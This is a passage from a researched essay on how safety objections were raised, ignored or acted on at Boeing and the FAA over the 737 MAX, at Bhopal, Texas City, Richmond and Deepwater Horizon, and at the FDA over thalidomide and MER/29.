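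Pressure from the company may explain some of this. In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives who felt pressure may have been more eager to respond, or more afraid to, so the true shares could be higher or lower. The survey covered representatives across Boeing, so it cannot show how many of those working on the MAX felt pressure, or whether any of them approved something they thought unsafe. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told investigators that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

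### What happened to the questions about MCAS

The earliest warning came in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS activating without cause and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew of it, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, airlines or pilots. The same documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, which matched FAA guidance, so a reader could take the slow response for an outlier.

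In December 2015 an authorised representative asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether some check took place. The question concerned the most important flaw, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor.

The danger grew on 30 March 2016, when Teal and Leverkuhn approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if the redesigned system failed. About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and investigators could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

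On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly worked against a test pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft (set the stabiliser so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant pressure on the controls). Afterwards, a member of Boeing's certification staff asked a colleague what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. The colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS "shuts down immediately". In a separate exchange, an engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety or certification issue. A colleague didn't think it was, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up "in a large mistrim", which is close to what happened in both crashes.

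Boeing reviewed the repeated activation, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Its test pilots in particular discounted the concerns, and nobody reported those concerns to the FAA.

Teal told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the way Boeing had organised the work makes his account believable. He signed off on key design decisions without supervising any of the engineers. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said.

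If Teal's account is true, no one overruled an objection to MCAS, because none reached a person with the power to change the design. The Challenger warning also failed to reach the top, but in that case a manager knew that engineers had objected and chose not to pass the objection on. At Boeing, engineers raised their concerns as questions and stopped when they got a reassuring answer. Even a courageous engineer who believed that MCAS shut down when a sensor failed would have had no reason to appeal. Boeing needed someone to test the answer, for example by feeding a false reading into a simulator and watching what MCAS did.

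Telling the FAA might have led to such a test. The international review team thought if the agency's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, a formal document examining the feature. The team believed this would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. However, the FAA's own test pilots knew about the 2016 redesign, because it affected their tests, and did not tell the agency's other offices.

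### Warnings about other dangers

After the crashes, people often grouped these questions with other warnings from inside Boeing that had little to do with MCAS.

One concerned a cockpit light. A design memo of November 2012 showed an indicator that would come on if MCAS failed to activate, but Boeing used the existing Speed Trim failure light instead. An email from May 2014 shows that employees were still unsure about this. According to the email, an MCAS failure counted as minor if the aircraft alerted the crew and major if it didn't, and Speed Trim "is not all that reliable". But in both crashes MCAS activated when it should not have, so a light that signalled the opposite fault would probably have stayed off. Its main value would have been to tell pilots that MCAS existed. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist, told Congress that pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged,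 which the light would not have done.

A second proposal came in February 2013, when an engineer asked about adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate that the aircraft can compare with its measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had it. Managers refused because of the cost and because the FAA might have required simulator training as a result. In 2019, after both crashes, Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX, described this decision in an internal complaint and argued that the system could have reduced the risk. In June 2020 he wrote to a Senate committee that Boeing had obtained certification through "hand-waving and deception". He argued that certifying the MAX as an amended version of a 1967 design had allowed Boeing to leave out modern crew-alerting systems.

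The 2013 emails support Ewbank's account that managers rejected the system, and his explanation of why. They do not show that anyone at the time connected the system with MCAS. Ewbank made that connection when he already knew how the aircraft had crashed. It is plausible, though, because a false angle-of-attack reading can also disturb the airspeed display, and the Lion Air aircraft had shown an airspeed warning on its previous flight.

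Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, that built the MAX, emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, on 9 June 2018, more than four months before the first crash. Pierson wrote that schedule pressure was harming quality and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Campbell met him five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would halt production over problems like these, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production.

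Pierson's email proves that he objected before the crashes, and he was overruled. But he was warning about work on the factory floor, not about flight software. The faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was a refurbished replacement that an airline mechanic had fitted the day before the crash.

| Warning | When | Did it concern the flaw behind the crashes? | What might have changed if Boeing had acted on it |
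|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS relies on one sensor and can activate repeatedly | December 2015 to June 2016 | Yes | Making MCAS compare both sensors would probably have prevented both crashes |
| Cockpit light for MCAS | 2012 to 2014 | Partly | Pilots would have known that MCAS existed, but the light signalled a different fault |
| Synthetic airspeed | February 2013 | Indirectly | It might have helped expose bad sensor data; MCAS would still have used one sensor |
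| Poor quality and schedule pressure in the factory | June 2018 | No | Fewer aircraft would have been flying, all with the same software |
| Ewbank's complaint and letter | 2019 and 2020 | Yes, among other things | Nothing about the crashes, which had already happened |

### When the FAA's own specialists objected

Even if Boeing's representatives had told the FAA's engineers about MCAS, those engineers would still have had to persuade their own managers, which they failed to do over another part of the MAX.

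The dispute was about the rudder cable. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut through an aircraft's controls, as happened in 1989 to a DC-10 that crash-landed in Iowa, killing 112 people. In 1997 the FAA had told Boeing that new engines on a later 737 would mean another look at this risk. In 2016, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that the MAX complied without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, which led to a formal review. In January 2017 an expert panel concluded that the proposed method did not meet the minimum level of safety, and a review board supported the panel. The responsible manager closed the matter, replying that the FAA had followed all its rules. The House Transportation Committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise, 13 of them technical experts.

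These specialists dissented through a formal process and the reviewers agreed with them, but the specialists lost because the review was only advisory. Neither MAX crash involved the rudder cable, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because engines rarely break apart in this way.

Something similar happened with lightning protection on the 787. Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the wing and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the new design because its experts feared that lightning could ignite fuel in the wings. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision. One official told investigators that Boeing had made it expensive to reject the design by building the wings first.

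The 787's batteries are a better test, because later events showed that the danger was real. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified in 2019, a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container in case of fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which concluded that the batteries needed no enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s gave off smoke or fire within weeks of each other. The FAA grounded the fleet, then required a vented container much like the one its engineer had suggested. Collins was recalling the proposal years later, but if he was right, adopting it would probably have prevented the grounding. Nobody died, so the case drew much less attention than the MAX.

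In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety organisation that ended in February 2020, 69% of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety issues, but 49% believed that nobody would address them. Only 1,814 of 7,147 employees responded, so these percentages may not represent the whole workforce.

### The defence of Boeing's engineers

Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations. Boeing expected pilots to recognise that the stabiliser was moving wrongly and to deal with it quickly, whatever the cause. It allowed them four seconds, a figure that came from FAA guidance. No rule required the company to report that one pilot had taken longer. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of experts whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer, and reported that all of them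 said no.

The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight offers some support for this view. MCAS misfired on that flight too, and the crew switched off power to the stabiliser and landed safely. But they relied on a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, to recognise the problem. The captain did not mention the switches in the log, so the next crew, which had only two pilots, did not know about the remedy.

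The defence helps explain how a competent engineer, applying an assumption the whole industry used, could have decided that repeated activation was not a safety issue. It does not excuse the answer about the faulty sensor, which was a mistake about how Boeing's own software worked. It is also hard to reconcile with leaving MCAS out of the manual, because Boeing was relying on pilots to diagnose a system they had never heard of. MCAS also violated Boeing's internal requirement that it should "not interfere with dive recovery".

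The House Transportation Committee concluded that the regulations were at fault if two compliant aircraft could crash within five months. Boeing's staff judged dissenters' concerns by asking whether the design violated a requirement, so a danger that the requirements did not cover would always pass.

Boeing did act on some safety problems during the same period. In March 2016 a test pilot accidentally shut down an engine because of a badly designed fuel switch, and Boeing eventually corrected the switch, although some senior officials were reluctant. In May 2017 it suspended MAX flights, days before the first delivery, after the engine maker warned of possibly defective parts. An engine shutdown and a supplier's warning are harder to dismiss than an engineer's question about what might happen if a sensor failed.

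### Whether Boeing's reporting channels now change decisions

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 for 20 months, while Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other reforms, the law made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with delegated engineers and ordered an expert panel to study safety culture. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) later examined how the law was being implemented.

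The law did not quickly make those engineers feel independent. In an FAA survey of Boeing's delegated staff between May and July 2021, 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 39% from 2016 because the two surveys asked about different things.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. This was much closer to the kind of problem Pierson had described in 2018, and MCAS played no part in it. Lean Blog's *Why Speak-Up Programs Fail* (2026) points out that Boeing already had Speak Up, a confidential channel for reporting concerns.

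The expert panel reported the following month. It had studied 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews, according to AirInsight. More than three years after Congress passed the law, the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers on safety, and employees who checked aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024).

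One dispute from this period shows that persistent objectors could change a decision. Fortune (2024) described two Boeing engineers with delegated authority who argued with supervisors for six months over company practices. Their union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), said they had avoided Speak Up because they feared supervisors would not listen. Boeing eventually re-evaluated the engineering work. The union alleged that both engineers then received identical negative performance reviews. Boeing called the allegations unsubstantiated and said it had zero tolerance for retaliation.

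Boeing employees have been filing many more reports through Speak Up. In early 2024, a Boeing vice president told reporters that employees had filed as many reports in January and February as in all of 2023, according to another Fortune article (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives a 220% increase in yearly reports and says that nearly 160,000 employees had received safety and quality training. The International Federation of Airworthiness links the increase to changes that made reports more anonymous and more independent of line managers.

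More reports could mean that employees trust the channel more, that there are more defects, or that training and publicity after the door-plug accident prompted people to report things they would once have mentioned to a supervisor. These numbers don't show how many decisions changed. For that, one would need to know how many reports stopped a delivery or altered a design, how many Boeing rejected, and whether the rejected ones later proved right. Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* praises the company for letting employees follow the progress of their reports, because people need to see management act. That should encourage reporting, but it doesn't ensure that Boeing responds correctly to the reports.

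Boeing and its engineers also disagreed about who should see the reports. In January 2024 the union proposed a joint programme with Boeing and the FAA. According to SPEEA (2024), Boeing's counterproposal would have severely restricted the programme and limited the union's and the FAA's oversight of Speak Up. A joint programme would give someone outside Boeing a chance to check a reassuring answer, which nobody outside the company had in June 2016. It would not guarantee a good decision, as the rudder cable dispute shows.

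## Competing with cost and production: chemical plants, refineries and an oil rig

Boeing's senior managers could say that nobody had told them about the flaw in MCAS. Managers at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, BP's refinery in Texas City and Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had a weaker case for saying so. Staff and company experts had warned of the danger for years, and the warnings had usually reached someone with a say over the budget. Managers put off repairs and kept the plants running, usually without incident.

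### Bhopal, 1984

Union Carbide, an American company, owned most of a plant in central India that made an insecticide from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 500 litres of water got into a tank holding 42 tonnes of MIC. The mixture heated up, a safety valve opened, and around 40 tonnes of MIC escaped and drifted over the shantytowns next to the plant. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) gives an official toll of 3,787 dead and more than 500,000 poisoned. Other estimates of the death toll range from 5,000 to 25,000.

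Workers had been complaining since 1976, when their unions wrote to the managers and the factory inspector about pollution inside the plant and got no answer. A leak of phosgene, another poisonous ingredient, killed an operator in December 1981, and two more leaks early in 1982 poisoned dozens of workers. One union then distributed 6,000 warning posters in the city, and a union leader went on hunger strike at the factory gate. The company banned union meetings on the site and laid off two union leaders.

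In May 1982 Union Carbide sent its own engineers from the United States to audit the plant. They found corroded pipes, too few pressure gauges, leaks of MIC and phosgene, and poorly qualified staff. They warned that a leak could result from "equipment failure, operation problems or maintenance problems", according to Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 05*, part of a series published by a campaign for the survivors. That October, MIC escaped from a broken valve, injured four workers and reached nearby homes.

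Repairs were an unwelcome expense for a plant that was losing about $4 million a year. Union Carbide had wanted to close it, but the Indian government wanted to save the jobs, so the company kept it open and cut costs drastically. The cuts in 1983 included layoffs, less maintenance and fewer inspections, roughly the opposite of what the audit called for. Governance Now's *Bhopal gas victims get too little justice, much too late* reports that prosecutors later argued that adequate repairs never followed the audit. In 2010 a court sentenced seven people to two years in prison for causing deaths by negligence.

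*The Crime of Union Carbide 06* quotes the works manager's reply to the union leader who complained in 1984. The manager said that the company's policy was to provide a safe workplace and told the union leader "to refrain from making vague and general complaints which have no basis". Thiokol's engineers had trouble putting numbers on their concern about the O-rings, but Bhopal's workers were in a much worse position because most of them spoke only Hindi and the operating manual was only in English.

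By December 1984 almost every system that should have contained a leak was out of use. Managers had shut down the refrigeration for the MIC tanks in June. The scrubber, a tower that neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, had been on standby since October. The flare, which should have burned any gas that got past the scrubber, was dismantled for maintenance. Someone had disconnected the high-temperature alarm because it rang constantly without refrigeration.

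It is hard to say whether acting on the audit would have prevented the disaster. The auditors did not oppose shutting off the refrigeration, which managers had already planned, and even a working scrubber was too small for such a large release. Investigators still disagree about how the water got in. Many blame workers washing out pipes, in which case the leaky valves and corrosion mattered a great deal. Union Carbide maintained that someone had connected a water hose directly to the tank, by mistake or as sabotage.

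The case for refrigeration is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the water got in. In its own report, quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, Union Carbide said the MIC was at 15–20°C instead of the required 0°C or so, and acknowledged that colder MIC would have reacted more slowly and left considerably more time.

Union Carbide's management received the most specific warning in September 1984, in an internal safety survey of its MIC unit in West Virginia, whose blueprints the company had used for Bhopal. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, the survey described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in the storage tank.

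### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit after maintenance at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid poured into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency releases, and shot out of the open stack on top. Its vapour exploded close to temporary trailers full of workers, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

A flare could have burned the escaping vapour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes several proposals over the previous 15 years to remove the refinery's open stacks. Managers rejected all of them, mainly because of cost. A 1993 plan that also covered new sewers would have cost $400 million. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it big enough for the unit that later exploded. A smaller line would save $150,000, and the refinery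 manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

Most of these proposals came from efforts to meet environmental rules, not from safety objections, and managers dropped them when they thought regulators would not insist. The full cost would have exceeded $150,000, because BP would still have had to connect the unit to the flare. The industry's design guidance did not consider a tower overflowing with liquid, so a system built in 2002 might have been too small. But the refinery's own safety standard required managers to phase out open stacks when they made major changes, and in 1997 they had replaced this one with another open stack.

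Other warnings concerned the condition of the whole refinery. A 2002 study seen by executives in London reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" and recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance. A follow-up found that the refinery had cut maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and that its staff tended to accept cuts without challenge. They could have resisted, as the head of another refinery did when BP told its refineries in 1999 to cut fixed costs by 25%. Texas City came close to that target, but the other refinery's head considered it unsafe and refused to make the full cut.

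In 2003 an inspector at Texas City recommended examining a furnace's outlet pipe. Nobody did, and in March 2004 the pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage.

Late that year the head of the refinery commissioned a survey of its safety culture. Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. In January 2005 they reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said that managers appeared to be under pressure to compromise safety for production. The refinery's leaders accepted the findings.

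By then the refinery's managers were objecting too. BP's refining executives had asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The head of the refinery argued that this was too deep and won back less than half of it. In February, refinery managers presented the survey's findings to visiting executives and asked for another $41 million in the 2006 budget. Five days later the health and safety manager wrote, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening." A business plan dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

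The executives had heard the warnings and considered intervening at Texas City, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they decided not to because injury rates had improved. Those rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, and are a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. BP's bonus scheme gave costs a weight of 50% and safety 10%, with the injury rate as the only safety measure. In 2003 the refinery dropped the completion of process-safety tasks, which are meant to prevent fires and explosions, from its bonus calculation. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

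The executives had some reason to doubt that Texas City needed more money. The refinery used 18% of the capital BP spent on environmental and safety compliance at its refineries while contributing 10% of their profits, and it spent more on maintenance than comparable refineries. But much of the recent increase in maintenance spending had gone on breakdowns, and in 2004 the refinery made over $1 billion, more than any other in the company. A confidential BP report later concluded that the executive in charge of refining had not given safety the same priority as commercial issues, according to ISHN, a trade magazine.

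The extra money for 2006 would have come too late to prevent the explosion. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. Someone might have prevented the explosion by insisting on repairing them first, which would have required a delay but no new refinery budget.

### Richmond, 2012

At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, sulphur in hot oil slowly corroded the carbon-steel pipe that carried it. Sections with little silicon could corrode up to 16 times as fast as the rest, and nobody could see which sections those were. Chevron measured the pipe regularly, but mainly at fittings that happened to contain more silicon, so its measurements made the whole pipe look sound.

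For years, staff asked for a complete inspection or a new pipe made of more resistant steel. The table is based on the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015).

| Date | The advice | The response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An inspector found corrosion in the section that later burst, and advised replacing the pipe at the next major shutdown, in 2007 | Planners refused because the official measurements showed enough metal |
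| February 2006 | Five specialists asked the manager of the unit to have the full length checked with experimental sensors | The manager agreed, but the refinery fitted sensors to only a small part of the pipe, and the readings proved unreliable |
| 2009 to 2011 | Chevron's metallurgists told its refineries to inspect every section of such pipes; Richmond's engineers asked to replace this one during the 2011 shutdown | Planners refused because no data showed that the pipe would fail within five years |
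| March 2012 | A corporate reliability specialist found that Richmond was not following the metallurgists' advice | The specialist told inspection staff but did not meet senior managers |

The planning team was trying to keep each shutdown short, since the unit stopped for major maintenance only about every five years. The team approved only work that met written criteria, which generally required measurements showing that the equipment needed attention. This made it very hard to get approval for an inspection meant to produce those measurements. As with Challenger, people who wanted more information had to prove the danger first.

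Planners for another unit told engineers to inspect its pipes while the unit was running. The planners overruled staff who thought this was unsafe, even though the refinery's database classed any pipe above 450°F as too hot to inspect that way.

Staff could have appealed to the manager of the unit but never did. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board could not say whether an appeal would have worked. It seems an appeal would have been worth trying, since the specialists who went straight to that manager in 2006 got approval. But the engineers had no experience of lobbying senior managers and no veto like the one NASA later gave its technical authority.

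In 2011 an engineer calculated how thin a small part of the pipe could safely become, and an inspector misunderstood and applied the figure to the full length. The two never met to discuss it. The refinery scheduled the pipe's replacement for 2016.

On 6 August 2012 the pipe began to leak, and two hours later it burst. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees, 18 of whom got out just before it caught fire. The other, a firefighter in protective clothing, escaped through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment, and about 20 of them were admitted to hospital.

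Afterwards Chevron finally inspected all 4,600 vulnerable sections of pipe in the unit. It found four more that were corroding faster than their neighbours, so a planner could have correctly said that almost all the pipes were fine.

### Why workers did not stop the job

The leak at Richmond gave workers one more chance to object. Under stop-work authority, any worker may halt a job they believe is unsafe. Chevron's policy had four steps: stop, notify, correct and resume. Such authority is meant to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but a worker still has to recognise the danger, tell others, often including someone more senior, that the job must stop, and hold that position until somebody fixes the problem.

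Workers at Richmond could not isolate the leaking pipe from the rest of the unit. Firefighters began pulling off its insulation to find the leak while oil at about 640°F was still flowing. A flash fire broke out, and they carried on. Some employees recommended shutting the unit down, but nobody formally invoked stop-work authority.

These employees' accounts to investigators suggest that people stay silent for reasons besides the commonly assumed fear of punishment. One said the unit should shut down but then left, explaining, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions, right?" The employee gave an opinion but then deferred, thinking the decision was the head operator's to make.

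A second employee suspected that the leak was higher up than the crew believed and asked whether they should stop and reconsider. A manager replied that it was an emergency. Everyone else seemed to agree, and the employee gave up, not wanting to "take any flack for stopping the job myself". The employee was afraid of blame and also unsure of being right, and it is harder to risk blame for a suspicion than for something one knows.

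Chevron's surveys help separate these motives. In 2010, 12% of operators and mechanics said that stopping unsafe work "could get you in trouble", up from 7% in 2008. Twice as many, 24%, thought it was probably best to tell a supervisor first. Respondents could pick only one answer, and some may have chosen the supervisor option because they feared trouble. Even so, a promise not to punish anyone would probably have left much of the reluctance in place.

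The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also cites a 2010 study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. When they did not intervene, they worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, or thought they could not effectively stop the work.

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had the authority to stop work. The main problem was uncertainty about whether the well was sealed. The crew tested it on 20 April 2010, and pressure kept building in the drill pipe when it should have stayed at zero. Some of the crew attributed this to a harmless effect of the heavy fluid in the well. A second test, on a different line, showed no flow, and BP's representatives on the rig accepted that the well was sealed. It blew out that night, killing 11 people.

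There was fear on the rig too. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of crew members felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the national commission that investigated the spill. But fear does not explain why the crew and BP's representatives went ahead after the test. They had persuaded themselves that the reading was harmless, so they had no reason to stop. As at Boeing, they needed someone who knew enough to reject the reassuring explanation.

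After the Richmond fire, Chevron wrote a protocol that deals with uncertainty and deference more directly. When a pipe leaks, operators, managers, inspectors and engineers must meet at a safe distance and work through a list of questions, including the likely cause and the pipe's corrosion history. The protocol also lists conditions that require a shutdown. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a leak like the one in 2012 would meet them, so no individual would have to argue for a shutdown.

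### Evidence that stopping or repairing works

Workers at Richmond had used stop-work authority successfully when someone skipped a step in a procedure, worked in dangerous weather or lacked protective equipment. Some of these halts probably prevented injuries, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board doesn't count them or compare the halted jobs with similar ones that continued. The halts also cost little, and sending a colleague back for a harness takes much less nerve than shutting down a refinery unit.

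The pipe's history is better evidence. In 2007 the planners replaced a stretch of the same line beyond the pumps because measurements showed it needed replacing. In 2011 they immediately replaced part of a wider section that inspectors had found dangerously thin. So on the same line, the same organisation acted when staff had measurements and refused when they had only expert advice. This is close to a matched comparison, although the stretch beyond the pumps also ran at higher pressure and needed thicker walls. Both replacements may have prevented a rupture, and neither attracted attention at the time.

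Another leak at Richmond, in April 2010, may have wrongly taught managers that they could safely overrule operators' objections. Operators raised serious concerns about running a unit with a leaking jet-fuel pipe. Managers kept it running for two days, until the leak got much worse, and then shut it down for repair. The operators' objection was reasonable, but overruling it did no obvious harm.

Near-miss reports can help only if people make them and someone acts on them. Texas City had eight earlier incidents involving the same blowdown system, and BP investigated two of them as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the level transmitter's range, and operators had not reported it. Texas City therefore can't show how much a working reporting system would have helped. Better evidence has to come from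 comparing many workplaces, as researchers have done with union and non-union mines.

### Slow deterioration and fixed dates

Richmond's engineers had ten years to make their case, while those who objected to launching Challenger had one evening. The extra time should have helped, because they could gather evidence, try different managers and wait for a scheduled shutdown. But a manager can keep putting off a problem that develops slowly without ever deciding to accept it.

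If a pipe has a 2% chance of bursting each year, a manager who postpones replacing it for a year will avoid a burst 49 times out of 50. If managers do this ten years in a row, the chance of a burst is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but each decision accepts only a 2% risk. A corroding pipe also becomes more dangerous over time, even though warnings sound less urgent after each year without a burst.

People also change jobs. The specialist responsible for promoting the metallurgists' advice at Chevron retired in 2010, and Chevron took four months to appoint a successor. At Texas City, the consultants found that managers could more easily avoid spending on ageing equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

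When engineers object to a launch, they are asking for one delay, and managers can see what it will cost. Fixing deterioration usually requires a large sum and has no obvious deadline, so a request for it has to compete with every other claim on the budget. Staff can sometimes set a deadline themselves, and the 2007 and 2011 shutdowns at Richmond were natural ones. Engineers could have asked the unit's manager to sign off on restarting with uninspected pipe, instead of asking planners to add another job to the list. The manager might still have restarted the unit, but would have had to take responsibility for the risk.

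## Authority to refuse: dissent over drug safety

Richmond's engineers could ask for a new pipe, but they could not stop the refinery from running the old one. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have sometimes been able to block a drug. In 1960 and 1961, the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while the drug company Richardson-Merrell pressed her to approve it. Beulah Jordan, a laboratory technician at the same company, had objected in 1959 to false data about another drug, MER/29, but had no power to block its approval, and the company sold it for almost two years.

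Kelsey's case shows that an objection is much stronger when the other side needs the objector's consent. But she worked for the regulator, which did not stand to profit from thalidomide, so her case can't show what a company's own staff can achieve.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960 and received the thalidomide application a month later. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave her the application because she was new and they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill. Europeans had been taking the drug since about 1957.

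At first, a company's drug application was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. But a reviewer could prevent this by telling the company in writing that its application was incomplete and listing the deficiencies. The company then had to supply what was missing and resubmit. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a physician examined each application, and a serious gap in any one of their areas was enough to hold it up.

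All three reviewers found problems with thalidomide. The chemist, who read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might be why large doses did them no harm. Kelsey, the physician, thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The Los Angeles Times (2015) mentions her colleagues' concerns but credits Kelsey with the chief objections.

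Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, who handled Merrell's dealings with the FDA, had seen the letter too, but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. In May Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly. Murray thought her letter slightly libellous.

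The nerve damage made Kelsey and her colleagues wonder whether thalidomide, which could injure an adult within a few months, might also injure a fetus exposed for nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies, though it offered to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 it brought in its clinical investigators to argue for approval. Kelsey recalled that their criticism of the FDA stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. The lack of data counted against the company, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it counted against Thiokol's engineers.

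On 30 November Murray telephoned the FDA to report that thalidomide's German manufacturer was withdrawing it because of a possible link with birth defects. The manufacturer had alerted Merrell the day before, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide killed or deformed more than 8,000 children worldwide, according to Braithwaite's *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984). Kelsey recalled that the FDA had identified about 17 affected births in the United States.

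Few cases offer better evidence that an objection prevented harm. Many people in Europe took the same drug, and the injuries to children there showed that the danger was real. If the FDA had let the first 60 days pass without objecting, Merrell could have been selling thalidomide for about a year before the news came from Germany. Nobody can say how many more American children it would have injured, partly because a warning label might have deterred some pregnant women.

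Kelsey said her objections were largely theoretical and rested on the lack of evidence that thalidomide was safe. She did not predict that the drug would cause missing arms and legs. A former FDA district director, whom Merrell hired in 1962, argued in another oral history for the FDA that Kelsey "was right for the wrong reasons" and very fortunate.

Kelsey was lucky with the timing. Merrell had offered warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy, and might eventually have satisfied her if the news from Germany had come a year later. But it seems unfair to say she acted for "the wrong reasons". She had noticed that nobody had ruled out harm to a fetus, and because she could withhold approval, she did not have to say what form the harm would take. The delay also gave doctors in Germany time to discover the harm.

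Her power was limited because her superiors could presumably have overruled her, though apparently none did, and because it covered only sales. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug and told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of these doctors until April 1962. The agency linked about ten of the American births to this supply.

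### MER/29 and the invented monkey

MER/29 lowered cholesterol, which most doctors thought would help prevent heart disease. In March 1959 Merrell finished testing it on monkeys and found abnormal changes in their blood. The head of the division responsible then ordered Jordan to falsify a chart of the results. He wanted her to record false body weights, extend some monkeys' records past the dates the laboratory killed them, and add a monkey that never existed.

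Jordan protested to her supervisor, who told her, "You do as he tells you and be quiet." She prepared the chart, and Merrell included it in its application to the FDA that July. This account comes from Salsman's (1967) California appeals court opinion in *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc*, which upheld damages for a man who developed cataracts after taking the drug.

The chart was one of many falsehoods. The table compares some of Merrell's results with its reports to the FDA, as Salsman described them.

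| Animals | What Merrell found | What it told the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Rats in an early study | All eight died | Four of the eight died |
| Monkeys, March 1959 | Abnormal blood changes | No blood changes |
| Rats, January 1960 | Nine of ten developed eye opacities | Eight of 20 had mild eye inflammation |
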